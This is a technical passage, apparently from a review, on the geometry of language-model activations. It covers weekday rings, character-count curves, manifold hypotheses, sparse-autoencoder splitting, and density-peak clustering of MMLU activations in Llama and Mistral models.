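Some models use this circular arrangement. Engels and colleagues gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". At the token "Monday", they changed the activation's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this redirected the answer almost as well as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the ring but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, against 7 expected from guessing, so a model can have the ring without being able to calculate with it. The ring might come from word statistics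 alone, as the circle did in Prieto and colleagues' small networks.

### The hole and the gap

A ring of days can be empty both in the middle and along the ring between one day and the next.

The hole doesn't separate the days from one another. If activations filled the ring evenly, a path around the edge from Monday to Thursday would never cross a sparse region. A straight line between the two days would pass within 0.22 radii of the centre, so low density on that line would be evidence only that the family is curved. Claim (d) requires a density valley, where even the best path crosses a sparse region. On a ring, this means a gap along the ring itself, for instance between Monday and Tuesday.

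Some activations also fall inside the circle. In Engels and colleagues' reconstructions of weekday activations, the largest principal component is an intensity that appears as the circle's radius, so they think of the whole shape as a cone. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that uncertainty also affects the radius. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and read the activation at the full stop. As the two days became closer to equally likely, the activation moved towards the centre along the line, or spoke, between the centre and one of the days. For days two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's, while the angle to the nearest day stayed at about a fifth of the angle between adjacent days.

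Engels and colleagues observed that the days of the week formed seven clusters around a ring, with nothing between them. To see whether times of day would fall in the gaps, they tried phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, the early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late one closer to Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the ring represents time continuously.

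Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with 22 clock times on each day and found the same shifts, but the largest was only 6.3°, compared with 44–60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of a similar size. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation among the hourly averages lay outside the plane of the ring. Moving an activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the ring, along the direction that separates early from late, changed it by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but in a direction nearly perpendicular to the weekday plane.

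To find out whether anything else fills the gap, Gupta and colleagues collected about 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. They used a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring, then projected the activations from the rest onto it. The results were far messier than those from the templates. Activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 radii around their average, and neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart.

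If that scatter were Gaussian and equal in all directions of the plane, and the seven days were equally common, the density halfway between neighbouring days such as Monday and Tuesday would be about the same as at the days themselves. Even at the centre of the hole, it would be about half as high.

Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which mostly shifts all seven days together and rarely rotates the ring. The researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation across all seven versions. This left seven clear clusters with a scatter of 0.23 radii. On the same Gaussian assumption, the density halfway between neighbours would then be about 5% of the density at a day.

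The weekdays therefore have a gap along the ring once the context is fixed. It is less clear whether natural activations have the gap claimed in (d). A gap that appears in a projection also exists in the full space, because any path of activations that bridged it there would also bridge it in the projection. But a projection can hide a gap, so the overlap in the plane doesn't rule out separation in the other 4,094 dimensions. Gupta and colleagues also warn that weekdays, as a discrete concept, may be especially likely to look discrete.

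### A curve that a model computes with

Character counts are a better test of continuity. They are whole numbers, but Gurnee and colleagues' study covers 150 of them, and the model's estimate is imprecise. Probes trained to read the count from early activations were typically off by five characters, so the activations for 42 and 43 characters must overlap heavily. Distant counts are easy to tell apart, but nothing suggests a gap between neighbouring ones.

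Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this curve. To decide whether a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the number of characters so far with the line width, which it can infer from earlier lines. It represents both quantities along curves. An attention head compares vectors by taking dot products after a linear transformation, and certain heads rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

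A circle shows why bending helps. Suppose that the count i sits at the angle iθ and the width k at the angle kθ. If the head first turns the count by an extra angle εθ, the dot product is

cos((k − i − ε)θ),

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain. On a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which simply grows with both numbers and has no peak to mark the end of a line. The real curve bends through more dimensions, which also helps to keep nearby counts distinguishable without making the vectors for large counts very long.

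One such head gives nearly the same output for 5 remaining characters as for 17, so the model uses several, with peaks at different distances from the end of the line. Together they place the number of remaining characters on a new curve that lies almost entirely in two dimensions. Later, the model combines this number with the length of the next word. A flat boundary between cases where the word fits and cases where it doesn't predicts line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

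Two interventions support this account by showing that the curve is part of how the model does the task. When the researchers deleted the subspace that represents the character count, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a text 42 characters into its line, they also subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count, which changed whether the model broke the line. Substituting a different number of remaining characters had the same effect.

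### When similarity measures distance

On a curve like this, the cosine between two counts does not reliably measure how far apart they are. It is high for neighbouring counts, negative for more distant ones and positive again for those still further apart. Gurnee and colleagues show that this rippling results from fitting many values into a few dimensions while keeping neighbours similar.

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) therefore hypothesize only that, for close concept values, the cosine between two representations falls as the distance between the values grows. They argue that a concept and its representation then have the same intrinsic geometry, meaning the geometry of distances along the manifold.

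Equal stretches of time can correspond to equal lengths of curve even if the curve bends so that 1950 and 2000 lie close together in space. Suppose that all representations have length 1 and that the cosine between those of two dates a short time δ apart is about 1 − cδ², where c is the same constant for all dates. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, which here is about 2cδ², so the distance is about δ√(2c). The path from 1950 to 1960 consists of many such short steps, so its length along the curve is √(2c) times ten years, the same as for any other decade.

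How the cosine falls as δ increases from zero determines whether the curve has a finite length. If the cosine were 1 − cδ, a step of δ would have a length of √(2cδ). Cutting a path into 100 times as many steps would then make it ten times as long, and its length would grow without limit as the steps got smaller.

Researchers estimate distances along a manifold by linking each activation to its nearest neighbours and adding up the links on the shortest route. This works for years or colours if there are enough examples in between. It can't show that the positions in between are occupied, because a route can cross a gap with one long link. The hypothesis predicts little about weekdays, because even adjacent days are about 51° apart.

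### Choosing between a line, a circle and clusters

The examples so far started from a shape someone had already noticed. Modell's manifold probe instead learns the shape from activations for which the value of a concept like the year is known. It first finds functions of that value, such as a smooth bump around 1975, that a linear readout can predict from the activation. It then finds the directions along which the activations vary with each function.

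Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b, using about 29,500 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and about 17,400 places in the United States. The input was only a title and creator, or a place name. In layer 16, release dates formed a curve and locations formed a bent sheet. Adding points from the curve to the activation shifted the model's answer for the release year, so the curve has some influence on the output.

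Modell also rotated the learned functions to make them easier to interpret, and reports that they approximately separate the decades and many of the states. This separation does not establish that the decades or states form clusters, because the rotation favours functions that are near zero for most values and would produce localised bumps even from a perfectly even curve. The rotated time functions were only moderately predictable, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.44 on new examples, so works from neighbouring decades probably overlap a good deal.

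Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare candidate shapes directly. Each candidate specifies how far apart any two values should be. For a line, it is the difference between them. For clusters, it is 0 within a category and 1 between categories. For dates on a circle, where δ is the difference as a fraction of a year, it is the straight-line distance 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ)). The method learns a linear projection W to three dimensions that reproduces these distances d as well as possible, and then computes the error, called stress, on activations it hasn't seen:

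S = Σ(|Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ| − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ².

The prompts were short texts about three people and dates, followed by the start of an answer. If the answer depended on who came first, a circle usually fitted the dates best at the last token of the prompt. If it depended on which person was born in a certain season, clusters fitted best. In the base version of Gemma-2-2B, the stress was about 4% for the circle and 0.06% for the season clusters. With four equally common seasons, a stress of 0.06% means a typical distance was off by about 2% of the spacing between clusters.

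Those clusters appear in a projection of new examples, so the gaps between them are real for these prompts. The dates themselves run continuously through the year, but the model groups them when asked for a category. The same concept can therefore be a continuum at one token and a set of clusters at another, so any description of the gap between two concepts must include what the model is doing at the time.

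Several shapes usually had similar stress, so the researchers had to resample their data 500 times to rank them. The method also compares only the shapes on its list, but it can detect a poor fit. When the researchers shuffled the values in one task, the stress of the line rose from about 10% to about 60%.

### How a dictionary cuts up a curve

Each entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a single direction, so no one entry can represent a whole curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that entries can represent a curve together. They can capture it, with the same small group of entries active at every point. They can shatter it, with separate entries for separate stretches. They can also dilute it across many redundant entries whose ranges partly overlap.

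Training can favour dividing a continuous curve among many SAE directions. Suppose that activations lie on a ring with a radius of 1 and that an SAE has three directions 120° apart. It can rebuild every point exactly with at most two of them. A point on one of the directions needs a strength of 1, but a point midway between two needs a strength of 1 from each, for a total of 2. With twelve directions 30° apart, the total never exceeds 1.04. Some SAEs are trained with a penalty on total strength, which favours twelve directions over three even though the ring has no divisions.

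Bhalla and colleagues confirmed in artificial data that the outcome depends on the settings. They mixed known shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals, and trained SAEs on the same data with different fixed numbers of active entries. With about four active entries, compact groups captured the shapes. The shapes shattered with fewer entries and became diluted with more.

Layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B showed mostly dilution. Rebuilding a known curve took many more dictionary entries than the curve has dimensions. Some entries for years responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Individual entries for weekdays favoured particular days. Colouring each point by its most active entry splits a smooth curve into a row of patches with sharp borders, which anyone who looks only at the dictionary could mistake for separate concepts.

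Entries that are never active together don't prove a gap either, because a continuum shattered into separate entries also produces them. The character-count entries in Claude 3.5 Haiku do overlap, with one active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, which at least shows that the positions between their peaks are in use.

It is also hard to work out which dictionary entries belong to the same shape. For colours, days and temperatures, the cosines between the entries' directions did not show this, although Engels and colleagues had found the weekday ring by grouping similar directions. Statistics on which entries are active together worked better.

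A researcher can also make the opposite mistake by averaging the activations for each of the seven days of the week and drawing a smooth curve through the averages, which produces a continuum that the model never uses. Bhalla and colleagues concede that the word "manifold" is used partly by convention and partly in the hope that it fits, since nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict definition.

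### One manifold for everything

In the most ambitious version of this idea, Mabrok proposes that at each layer a single smooth, connected, low-dimensional manifold contains every activation the model can produce. As stated, this is almost impossible to refute. A model with a limited context length has only finitely many possible inputs, and therefore finitely many activations at each layer, and a smooth curve can be drawn through any finite set of points. To be testable, the hypothesis needs to limit how sharply the manifold can bend between neighbouring activations.

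The embedding table is a more testable case. If the rows around a token form a k-dimensional sheet, the number of rows within a distance r grows like rᵏ, so a log-log plot of that number against r is a straight line with slope k. If the sheet has some thickness, the slope is steeper at small distances, where the thickness adds dimensions, and shallower farther out. A slope that rises with distance fits neither a thin sheet nor a thick one. It could occur at the end of a thread that leads into a ball, where the number of dimensions increases from one to many.

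*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* uses this kind of test and, as the first section noted, rejects a smooth surface around some tokens. According to Mabrok's summary, the result shows that the rows fit neither a manifold nor a fibre bundle, a more general structure with a small extra space attached at each point of a surface. A single irregular token is enough to refute the claim that the whole table is a manifold. The result conflicts with part of Mabrok's own hypothesis, which places the token embeddings on the manifold of the initial layer.

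The rejection covers only the table. Mabrok argues that the later layers organise activations onto a smooth manifold, and cites the low intrinsic dimensions as confirmation. But a low estimate is equally consistent with separate clusters or with several intersecting surfaces of different dimensions.

Modell and Bhalla and colleagues assume instead that an activation is a sum of points from several manifolds, one for each concept present. A sentence about a Tuesday in 1975 would combine a point on the weekday manifold with a point on the curve of years. If 20 one-dimensional concepts vary independently in a set of texts, the activations have about 20 dimensions, which is in the range that Mabrok reports. Other texts would involve other concepts, so the activations as a whole would form many overlapping sheets rather than one surface.

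Claim (d) would remain open even if the manifold were connected. A dumbbell-shaped manifold is connected, but if nearly all the activations are in its two ends, the bar between them is a density valley.

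## Low density between clusters

The ring of weekdays showed that whether a gap separates two families depends on the best route between them, not the straight one. Testing claim (d) therefore requires finding that route and measuring the density along it.

### The best path between two peaks

The density ρ(x) at a point x is the share of activations per unit of volume around it. Every path between two density peaks A and B has a lowest density somewhere along the way, and the best path is the one whose lowest density is highest. That value is

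ρ_AB = max over all paths from A to B of [min of ρ(x) along the path].

ρ_AB is the highest density that some path between the peaks of clusters A and B never drops below. If density were height on a map, ρ_AB would be the height of the pass, or saddle point, on the route between the two summits that descends the least. A density valley separates A and B if ρ_AB is much lower than the density at the lower of the two peaks.

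The simplest case is two round Gaussian clouds with equal weights, the same spread σ and centres a distance s apart. Any path from one centre to the other crosses the plane halfway between them, and the density on that plane is highest at the midpoint of the centres. The straight line is therefore the best path, and the midpoint is the saddle point. Each cloud's density there is exp(−s²/8σ²) times its density at its own centre, so when the clouds are far apart, the total density at the midpoint is about 2 exp(−s²/8σ²) times the density at a peak.

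| Distance between centres | Number of peaks | Density at the midpoint, relative to a peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 1 | no valley |
| 3σ | 2 | 64% |
| 4σ | 2 | 27% |
| 6σ | 2 | 2% |
| 8σ | 2 | 0.07% |

The sum of the two bell curves has only one peak when their centres are up to 2σ apart. A bell curve bends downwards within σ of its centre and upwards farther out. If the midpoint is less than σ from both centres, both curves bend downwards there, so their sum can't have a dip.

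These figures hold in any number of dimensions. If the clouds aren't round but share a covariance matrix C, √(ΔᵀC⁻¹Δ) replaces s/σ, where Δ is the difference between the centres. Two clouds can therefore be far apart with no dip in density between them if both are stretched along the line that joins them.

### Mass, density and norm

In thousands of dimensions, the density at a point does not have to be low just because no activation ever falls near it. This is true even for a single Gaussian cloud with no clusters.

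In a cloud with 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of σ, a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 4,096 squares that average σ² each. The distance is therefore about 64σ, and it varies by only about 0.7σ between samples. The midpoint of two samples is only about 64σ/√2, or 45σ, from the centre, because averaging two independent values halves the variance of each coordinate. The chance that a random sample lies that close to the centre is less than one in 10¹⁷⁰.

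The density nevertheless rises along the straight line from either sample to the midpoint. A Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), where r is the distance from the centre. Since r² is 4,096σ² at a sample but only 2,048σ² at the midpoint, the density is e¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁴⁴⁵, times higher at the midpoint.

Samples are so rare at 45σ because there is little volume at that radius. The volume of a thin shell around the centre is proportional to r⁴⁰⁹⁵, so the shell at 45σ is about 10⁶¹⁶ times smaller than the one at 64σ. The density is higher at 45σ, but this makes up for only part of the difference in volume.

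So the mass near a point (the share of activations in that region), the density at the point and its norm (the length of the vector) do not always change together. The midpoint in this example has an unusual norm and lies in a shell with almost no mass, but it is not in a density valley. If an experimenter lengthens the midpoint to 64σ, its norm becomes ordinary and its density equals that of the samples.

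Conversely, a point can have a typical norm and still lie deep in a valley between clusters. If two such clouds are centred at 6σ and −6σ on the first coordinate, a typical sample is 64.3σ from the midpoint between the centres. A point whose first coordinate is zero, and whose other coordinates are typical, is 64.0σ away. Their norms are too close to tell the two points apart, but the density at the second is about 30 million times lower.

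*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that activation norms concentrate in a thin shell, as in the Gaussian example. The result covers seven language models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 2,304 to 8,192 dimensions. If two activations both have length r and the cosine between them is c, their midpoint has length r√((1 + c)/2). This is 71% of r for perpendicular activations, which puts the midpoint well short of the shell, but 99% of r for activations with a cosine of 0.95.

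The second figure can mislead. The same paper notes that a few coordinates account for a disproportionate part of the norm and stay roughly constant across inputs. These coordinates raise the cosine between any two activations, and averaging barely changes them. The rest of the vector, which varies between texts, can still be 29% too short at a midpoint whose total norm looks normal. A synthetic activation can therefore be unusual in its total length, in the length of the part that varies, or in density. If a model reacts oddly to the activation, the experimenter needs to know which of these is unusual.

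### Finding peaks and saddle points in a sample

Nobody knows the true density of a model's activations, so a test for valleys has to estimate it from a sample. Density-peak clustering does this without a preset number of clusters. In the original version the user picked the peaks, which *DADApy* (2022), the description of a software package that contains the method, calls an obvious source of errors. d'Errico, Facco and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic topography of high-dimensional data sets by non-parametric Density Peak clustering*, replaced this choice with a statistical test. Applied to language models, the method has six steps:

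1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension d from the distances between each activation and its 16th and 32nd nearest neighbours.
2. Estimate the density at each activation as ρ = k/(NV), where k is 16, N is the number of activations, and V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball that reaches to the 16th neighbour.
3. Mark an activation as a peak if it is denser than all of its 16 nearest neighbours and isn't among the 16 nearest neighbours of any denser activation.
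4. Put every other activation in the same cluster as its nearest neighbour of higher density, so that each one leads uphill to a peak.
5. Find the border between each pair of clusters. An activation lies on the border if one of its 16 nearest neighbours belongs to the other cluster and no member of its own cluster is closer to that neighbour. The densest activation on the border is the saddle point.
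6. Merge two clusters if the saddle point isn't reliably less dense than the peak, and repeat until every remaining peak passes.

The volume in step 2 is proportional to rᵈ, where r is the distance to the 16th neighbour and d is the dimension. If that neighbour is 10% farther away, the estimated density falls by a factor of 2.6 in 10 dimensions and by a factor of about 10¹⁷⁰ in 4,096. Setting d to the number of components in the vector would therefore make small differences in distance look like huge drops in density.

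The method also works only if the intrinsic dimension is actually low. Suppose two Gaussian clouds have centres 4σ apart. If they fill 4,096 dimensions, two points from the same cloud are typically 90.5σ apart and two points from different clouds 90.6σ, so you can hardly tell which cloud an activation belongs to from its nearest neighbours. In 16 dimensions the distances are 5.7σ and 6.9σ, which are different enough to be useful.

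Steps 3 to 5 use only activations in the sample. The method never estimates density at a midpoint or any other synthetic point, so it avoids confusing density with norm. The best path becomes a chain of real activations, and the saddle point is the activation in that chain with the lowest density. If two clusters have no border activations, the method records their saddle density as zero.

### How deep a valley has to be

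A finite sample has chance bumps in its density, and step 3 marks each of them as a peak. The test in step 6 is meant to remove these. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, merge two clusters if

ln ρ_peak − ln ρ_saddle < 2Z√((4k + 2)/(k(k + 1))).

The square root is the estimated error of a log density, and the difference must exceed Z times the errors. A higher Z removes more chance bumps but also merges real peaks separated by shallow valleys.

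With k = 16 and Z = 1.6, the right-hand side is 1.58. A peak then counts as a separate cluster only if the density at the saddle point is less than about 21% of the density at the peak, so two Gaussian clouds 4σ apart would count as one cluster. The later study of language models used the same k and Z but doesn't state its error formula. If it used the simpler error 1/√k, the limit would be 45%. At Z = 4, the limit is 2% with the first formula and 14% with the simpler one.

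A valley that passes this test is significantly less dense than the peaks, but it can be far from empty. In 10 dimensions, a saddle point has a fifth of the peak's density if its 16th-nearest neighbour is just 17% farther away than the peak's.

D'Errico and colleagues tested their version of the method, in which the number of neighbours varies from point to point, on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The clusters matched the ten digits well, with a normalised mutual information of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. One cluster mixed ones, twos and sevens, and another mixed fours and nines. The researchers found the images in these two clusters hard to tell apart even by eye.

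### Exam questions in Llama and Mistral

The most direct evidence for valleys in language models comes from Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They took up to 200 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, for a total of 9,181. They ran these through six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families and recorded each layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. Each question appeared alone or after one, two or five worked examples from its subject. They also tested versions of the models that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on similar questions.

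Each activation was taken just after the normalisation step at the start of a layer. This step removes most differences in length, so any low-density regions found separate groups of activations that point in different directions. Two groups that differed only in length would have merged.

In Llama-3-8B, the number of peaks depended on the layer and the prompt. With worked examples, the first half of the network had 60 to 70 peaks, close to the number of subjects. Without them, it had fewer than 40, and so did the fine-tuned model. After layer 16, the count fell to between 10 and 20 in all cases.

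The researchers compared the clusters with the subjects using the adjusted Rand index. The plain Rand index is the share of question pairs that two groupings either both put together or both keep apart. With 57 groups, this share is high even for unrelated groupings, because both keep almost every pair apart. If the groups were equal in size, two unrelated groupings would agree on 96.6% of pairs. The adjusted index corrects for this chance agreement. Like the adjusted mutual information described earlier, it is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match.

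Without examples, the index stayed below 0.27. With five examples, it reached 0.82 in Llama-3-8B, 0.72 in Llama-3-70B and 0.63 in Mistral-7B, though the paper's appendix gives 0.65 and 0.53 for the last two. In layer 4 of Llama-3-8B, more than 80% of the members came from a single subject in 75 of the 77 clusters.

The density at the saddle points between clusters also reflected how the subjects were related. When the researchers joined clusters in order of this density, medicine joined biology, mathematics joined physics and chemistry, and philosophy formed a group with jurisprudence and moral disputes. Similar groups appeared in the other models.

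Repeating the analysis with other values of Z shows how deep the valleys in Llama-3-8B are:

| Z | Five examples | No examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (keep every bump) | 110 peaks, index 0.72 | 70 peaks, index 0.28 | 69 peaks, index 0.35 |
| 1.6 | 77 peaks, index 0.82 | 34 peaks, index 0.15 | 34 peaks, index 0.23 |
| 4 | 57 peaks, index 0.81 | 13 peaks, index 0.02 | 17 peaks, index 0.05 |

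For prompts without examples at Z = 1.6, the paper's text gives 43 peaks and an index of about 0.25. With five examples, the valleys between subjects remain even under the strictest test. Without examples, most of them disappear, and even at Z = 0 one cluster contains 22 subjects. The same questions therefore provide good evidence for claim (d) when the prompt includes five examples, but hardly any when it includes none.

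These results depend on the intrinsic dimension, d, which was at most 16.5 with five examples and reached 21 in the fine-tuned model. The logarithm of the ratio between two densities is proportional to d, so an error in d makes every valley deeper or shallower by the same factor on a log scale. If a saddle point's 16th neighbour is 10% farther away than the peak's, the density ratio is 4.6 in 16 dimensions and 7.4 in 21. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) also measured intrinsic dimension in Llama-3-8B on MMLU but found the opposite pattern, with a lower dimension after fine-tuning than with worked examples. A modest error in d can't explain the large contrast between the first two columns of the table, but the exact number of peaks is less reliable.

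### Activations that belong to no peak

d'Errico and colleagues call a point part of the halo if its density is below that of the lowest saddle point, because its assignment to a cluster is then unreliable. The remaining points are core points. Before layer 17 of Llama-3-8B, core points made up about 0.6 of the activations with worked examples and about 0.2 without. (The main text of the study defines them by the lowest saddle point, but a figure caption in its appendix uses the highest, which would be a much harder standard to meet.)

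Even in the most favourable case, about four in ten activations had no reliable cluster. These halo points can lie on the outskirts of one cluster, far from every other, rather than in the valleys between clusters. In a single round Gaussian cloud with 16 dimensions, a typical point has only about 0.03% of the density at the centre. The fraction of core points doesn't show how many halo points lie on the outskirts of a single cluster.

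### What happens to the valleys in later layers

In the second half of the network, the model has to choose among the letters A, B, C and D. In the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, four or five large clusters held more than 70% of the activations between layers 20 and 30, and over 90% of the members of these clusters shared the same answer letter. With five worked examples and no fine-tuning, a single cluster held 70% of the activations in the last layers, and the clusters' agreement with the answers stayed below 0.05.

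Both versions were about 65% accurate, so the model doesn't need valleys between the answers to reach that accuracy. Doimo and colleagues explain that activations can be on the correct side of a decision boundary and still be close to it. The evenly filled square in the first section is an extreme case, since a line can divide it without error. In Llama-3-70B, which is more accurate, about 80% of the activations in the later layers also formed five large peaks with worked examples, and four of these peaks each contained mostly one letter.

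### Whether the choice of questions created the valleys

Exam questions come from a syllabus, and few belong to two subjects. A collection built from 57 separate subjects may therefore leave out the texts that would fall between the subjects' clusters.

Even a small number of such texts could substantially raise the density between clusters. Suppose that physics texts and biology texts form two equal Gaussian clouds 6σ apart, so that the saddle point has 2% of the density at a peak. If 10% of all texts concern biophysics and form a third cloud of the same width halfway between them, the lowest density on the path rises to 24% of the peak, which might not pass the test at Z = 1.6. If the three clouds are equally large, it rises to 64%. A researcher who collects only physics and biology texts would then find two well-separated clusters where ordinary text forms a continuous band.

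The results without worked examples count against the simplest version of this objection. They come from the same 9,181 questions, but most subjects don't have their own peak, so separate sampling is not enough to produce valleys.

Image networks lead to the same conclusion. Doimo and colleagues ran 90,000 images from 300 categories through ResNet152, a 152-layer image classifier. The raw images formed two main density peaks, roughly for light and dark pictures. By layer 34 there was a single peak, despite the 300 categories. At layer 97 there were two main peaks again, which Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, identifies as animals and objects. Peaks for single categories appeared only close to the output. Image GPT, which learns to generate images without labels, is trained more like a language model than ResNet152 is. Its peaks didn't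 correspond to the categories at all.

The worked examples raise a more serious problem. The researchers drew them from a set that has only five per subject, so all five-example prompts in chemistry contain the same five solved questions and differ only in the sixth question. Prompts in other subjects contain none of those five. The peaks could reflect this shared text as much as the shared topic.

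Some of the results fit this explanation. The agreement with subjects was highest in layers 3 to 7, before most of the model's processing. It was also high in weak models. With five examples, Llama-2-7B reached an index of 0.76, higher than Mistral-7B, although it answered only about 46% of the questions correctly and Mistral answered about 63%. If the peaks depended on good knowledge of the subjects, one would expect Mistral to have the higher index.

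The results for prompts with a single example suggest that copied text alone does not determine the peaks. If it did, each subject should split into about five groups, one for each possible example, for a total of about 285, but the number of peaks stayed close to the number of subjects. However, each group would have only about 32 members on average, twice the number of neighbours in the density estimate, so the method might not be able to separate them. Subjects also merge in a sensible order, which is hard to attribute to copied text because chemistry and physics prompts have no examples in common, although they do share vocabulary.

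Doimo and colleagues repeated the analysis of Llama-3-8B on about 6,700 questions from four other datasets, and the index again exceeded 0.8 with worked examples. This doesn't settle the matter, because these questions also came from separate subjects, ten in all. Drawing new examples for every question from a large pool would distinguish the effect of a shared topic from that of shared text. Adding questions that belong to two subjects would show whether the low-density regions between clusters fill up.

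### Valleys between words

The last token of the prompt is probably the same for every exam question, so the peaks at that position can't simply reflect which word the model is reading, though peaks at other positions might. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) measures the fraction of a token's nearest neighbours that are other occurrences of the same word. The number of neighbours equals the number of other occurrences in the sample, so a fraction of 1 means that all of those occurrences are closer to the token than any other word is.

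The fraction was close to 1 in early and middle layers, so a density map of mixed text in an early layer would probably show one cloud per word. In samples with a varied vocabulary, the fraction fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 by the final layers, still far above what it would be without clustering.

For families of concepts, claim (d) therefore requires more than a valley between members of different families. A valley between "Tuesday" and "Lyon" is weak evidence for a gap between weekdays and cities if an equally deep valley separates "Tuesday" from "Friday". The density at the saddle points among the weekdays would have to be clearly higher than at those between weekdays and cities, as it was among the sciences for the exam questions.

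### Ordinary text

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this test on a language model's activations for ordinary text. Doimo and colleagues list "generic textual sources" among the data that would make their findings more general. The nearest later work is *Discovering Multi-Scale Semantic Structure in Text Corpora* (2025), which builds density-based trees from embeddings of large text collections. It finds meaningful groups at several scales, only some of which match existing subject classifications. But it uses embeddings to map the contents of a collection and doesn't follow activations through a model's layers.

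Ordinary text also makes the test harder, because it varies in more ways than exam questions do and so probably has a higher intrinsic dimension. Doimo and colleagues consider density estimates reliable up to about 15 to 20 dimensions, depending on the data. Above that, finding no low-density region between weekdays and cities could mean either that activations fill the space between them or that the sample was too small to show the gap.

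## Boundaries where the model's response changes abruptly

A sensitivity boundary is a place where a small change in an activation causes a large change in later layers or in the output. Like a density valley, it could separate "Tuesday" from "Lyon", but the density at a layer depends on the sampled texts and the layers before it, while the sensitivity depends on the layers after it.

### Density and sensitivity can come apart

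Let F(x) be the vector that the model computes some layers later from an activation x, with the earlier tokens held fixed. The sensitivity at x in the direction of a unit vector u is the speed at which F changes as x starts to move that way:

s(x, u) = limit of |F(x + tu) − F(x)| / t as t shrinks to zero.

A sharp boundary in the model's response need not coincide with a valley, a region where activations are sparse. Suppose activations fill a line evenly, and the later layers turn every point on the left half into 0 and every point on the right half into 1. There is a sharp boundary in the middle but no valley. If the activations instead form two tight groups with nothing between them, and the later layers double every value, there is a deep valley but no sharp boundary, because the sensitivity is 2 everywhere.

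A researcher could also change the density or the sensitivity alone in a real model. Dropping all biology texts from the sample changes the density without changing any weight. Retraining only the later layers changes the sensitivity at an earlier layer but leaves the activations there unchanged.

Abrupt changes in the model's response are probably still connected to the low-density valleys between clusters. Training shapes the response mainly where the training text puts activations, so an abrupt change in an empty region does little harm. A boundary at one layer can also produce a valley at a later one. Suppose activations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the later layers halve all distances except in the middle tenth, which they stretch by a factor of 5.5. The results still run from 0 to 1, but the middle tenth of the activations now covers 55% of that range, at one-eleventh of the density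 on either side. Later layers also bring groups together, so valleys don't always deepen from layer to layer. In Llama-3-8B, the number of density peaks among exam questions fell in the second half of the network.

### Why computing in superposition needs error correction

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect flat stretches in a model's response, with steep boundaries between them. The toy networks described earlier had to handle interference only once, when they recovered their features. Hänni and colleagues study networks that must compute with such features over many layers.

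In their model, every feature is either present or absent, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the few features present. A feature counts as readable with error ε if the activation's dot product with some fixed vector is always within ε of 1 when the feature is present and within ε of 0 when it is absent.

A layer can compute whether both features in each pair are present. A simple method uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Another method uses fewer neurons by connecting each one to a random subset of the features, so that it activates when at least two of them are present. To check a given pair, the network averages the neurons whose subsets contain both features. Other features sometimes activate the same neurons, which adds a small error to the average.

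The next layer computes with these slightly wrong values, and in the worst case the error grows exponentially. If every layer tripled it, an error of 0.01 would reach 0.81 after four layers, and the network could no longer distinguish present features from absent ones. Hänni and colleagues therefore place a correcting layer after every computing layer. If the incoming errors are small enough, the correcting layer returns the same features with much smaller errors. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with d dimensions can then handle about d^1.5 features at each step, or about 262,000 features when d is 4,096.

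For a single feature with a noisy value z, two ReLUs are enough to correct the error:

g(z) = 2 ReLU(z − ¼) − 2 ReLU(z − ¾).

The function g maps anything below ¼ to 0 and anything above ¾ to 1, so errors of up to ¼ disappear. Between these limits, g doubles differences, turning 0.45 and 0.55 into 0.4 and 0.6. After g is applied five times, only starting values within about 0.016 of ½ give a result other than 0 or 1, so the response is flat except for a narrow, steep stretch around ½.

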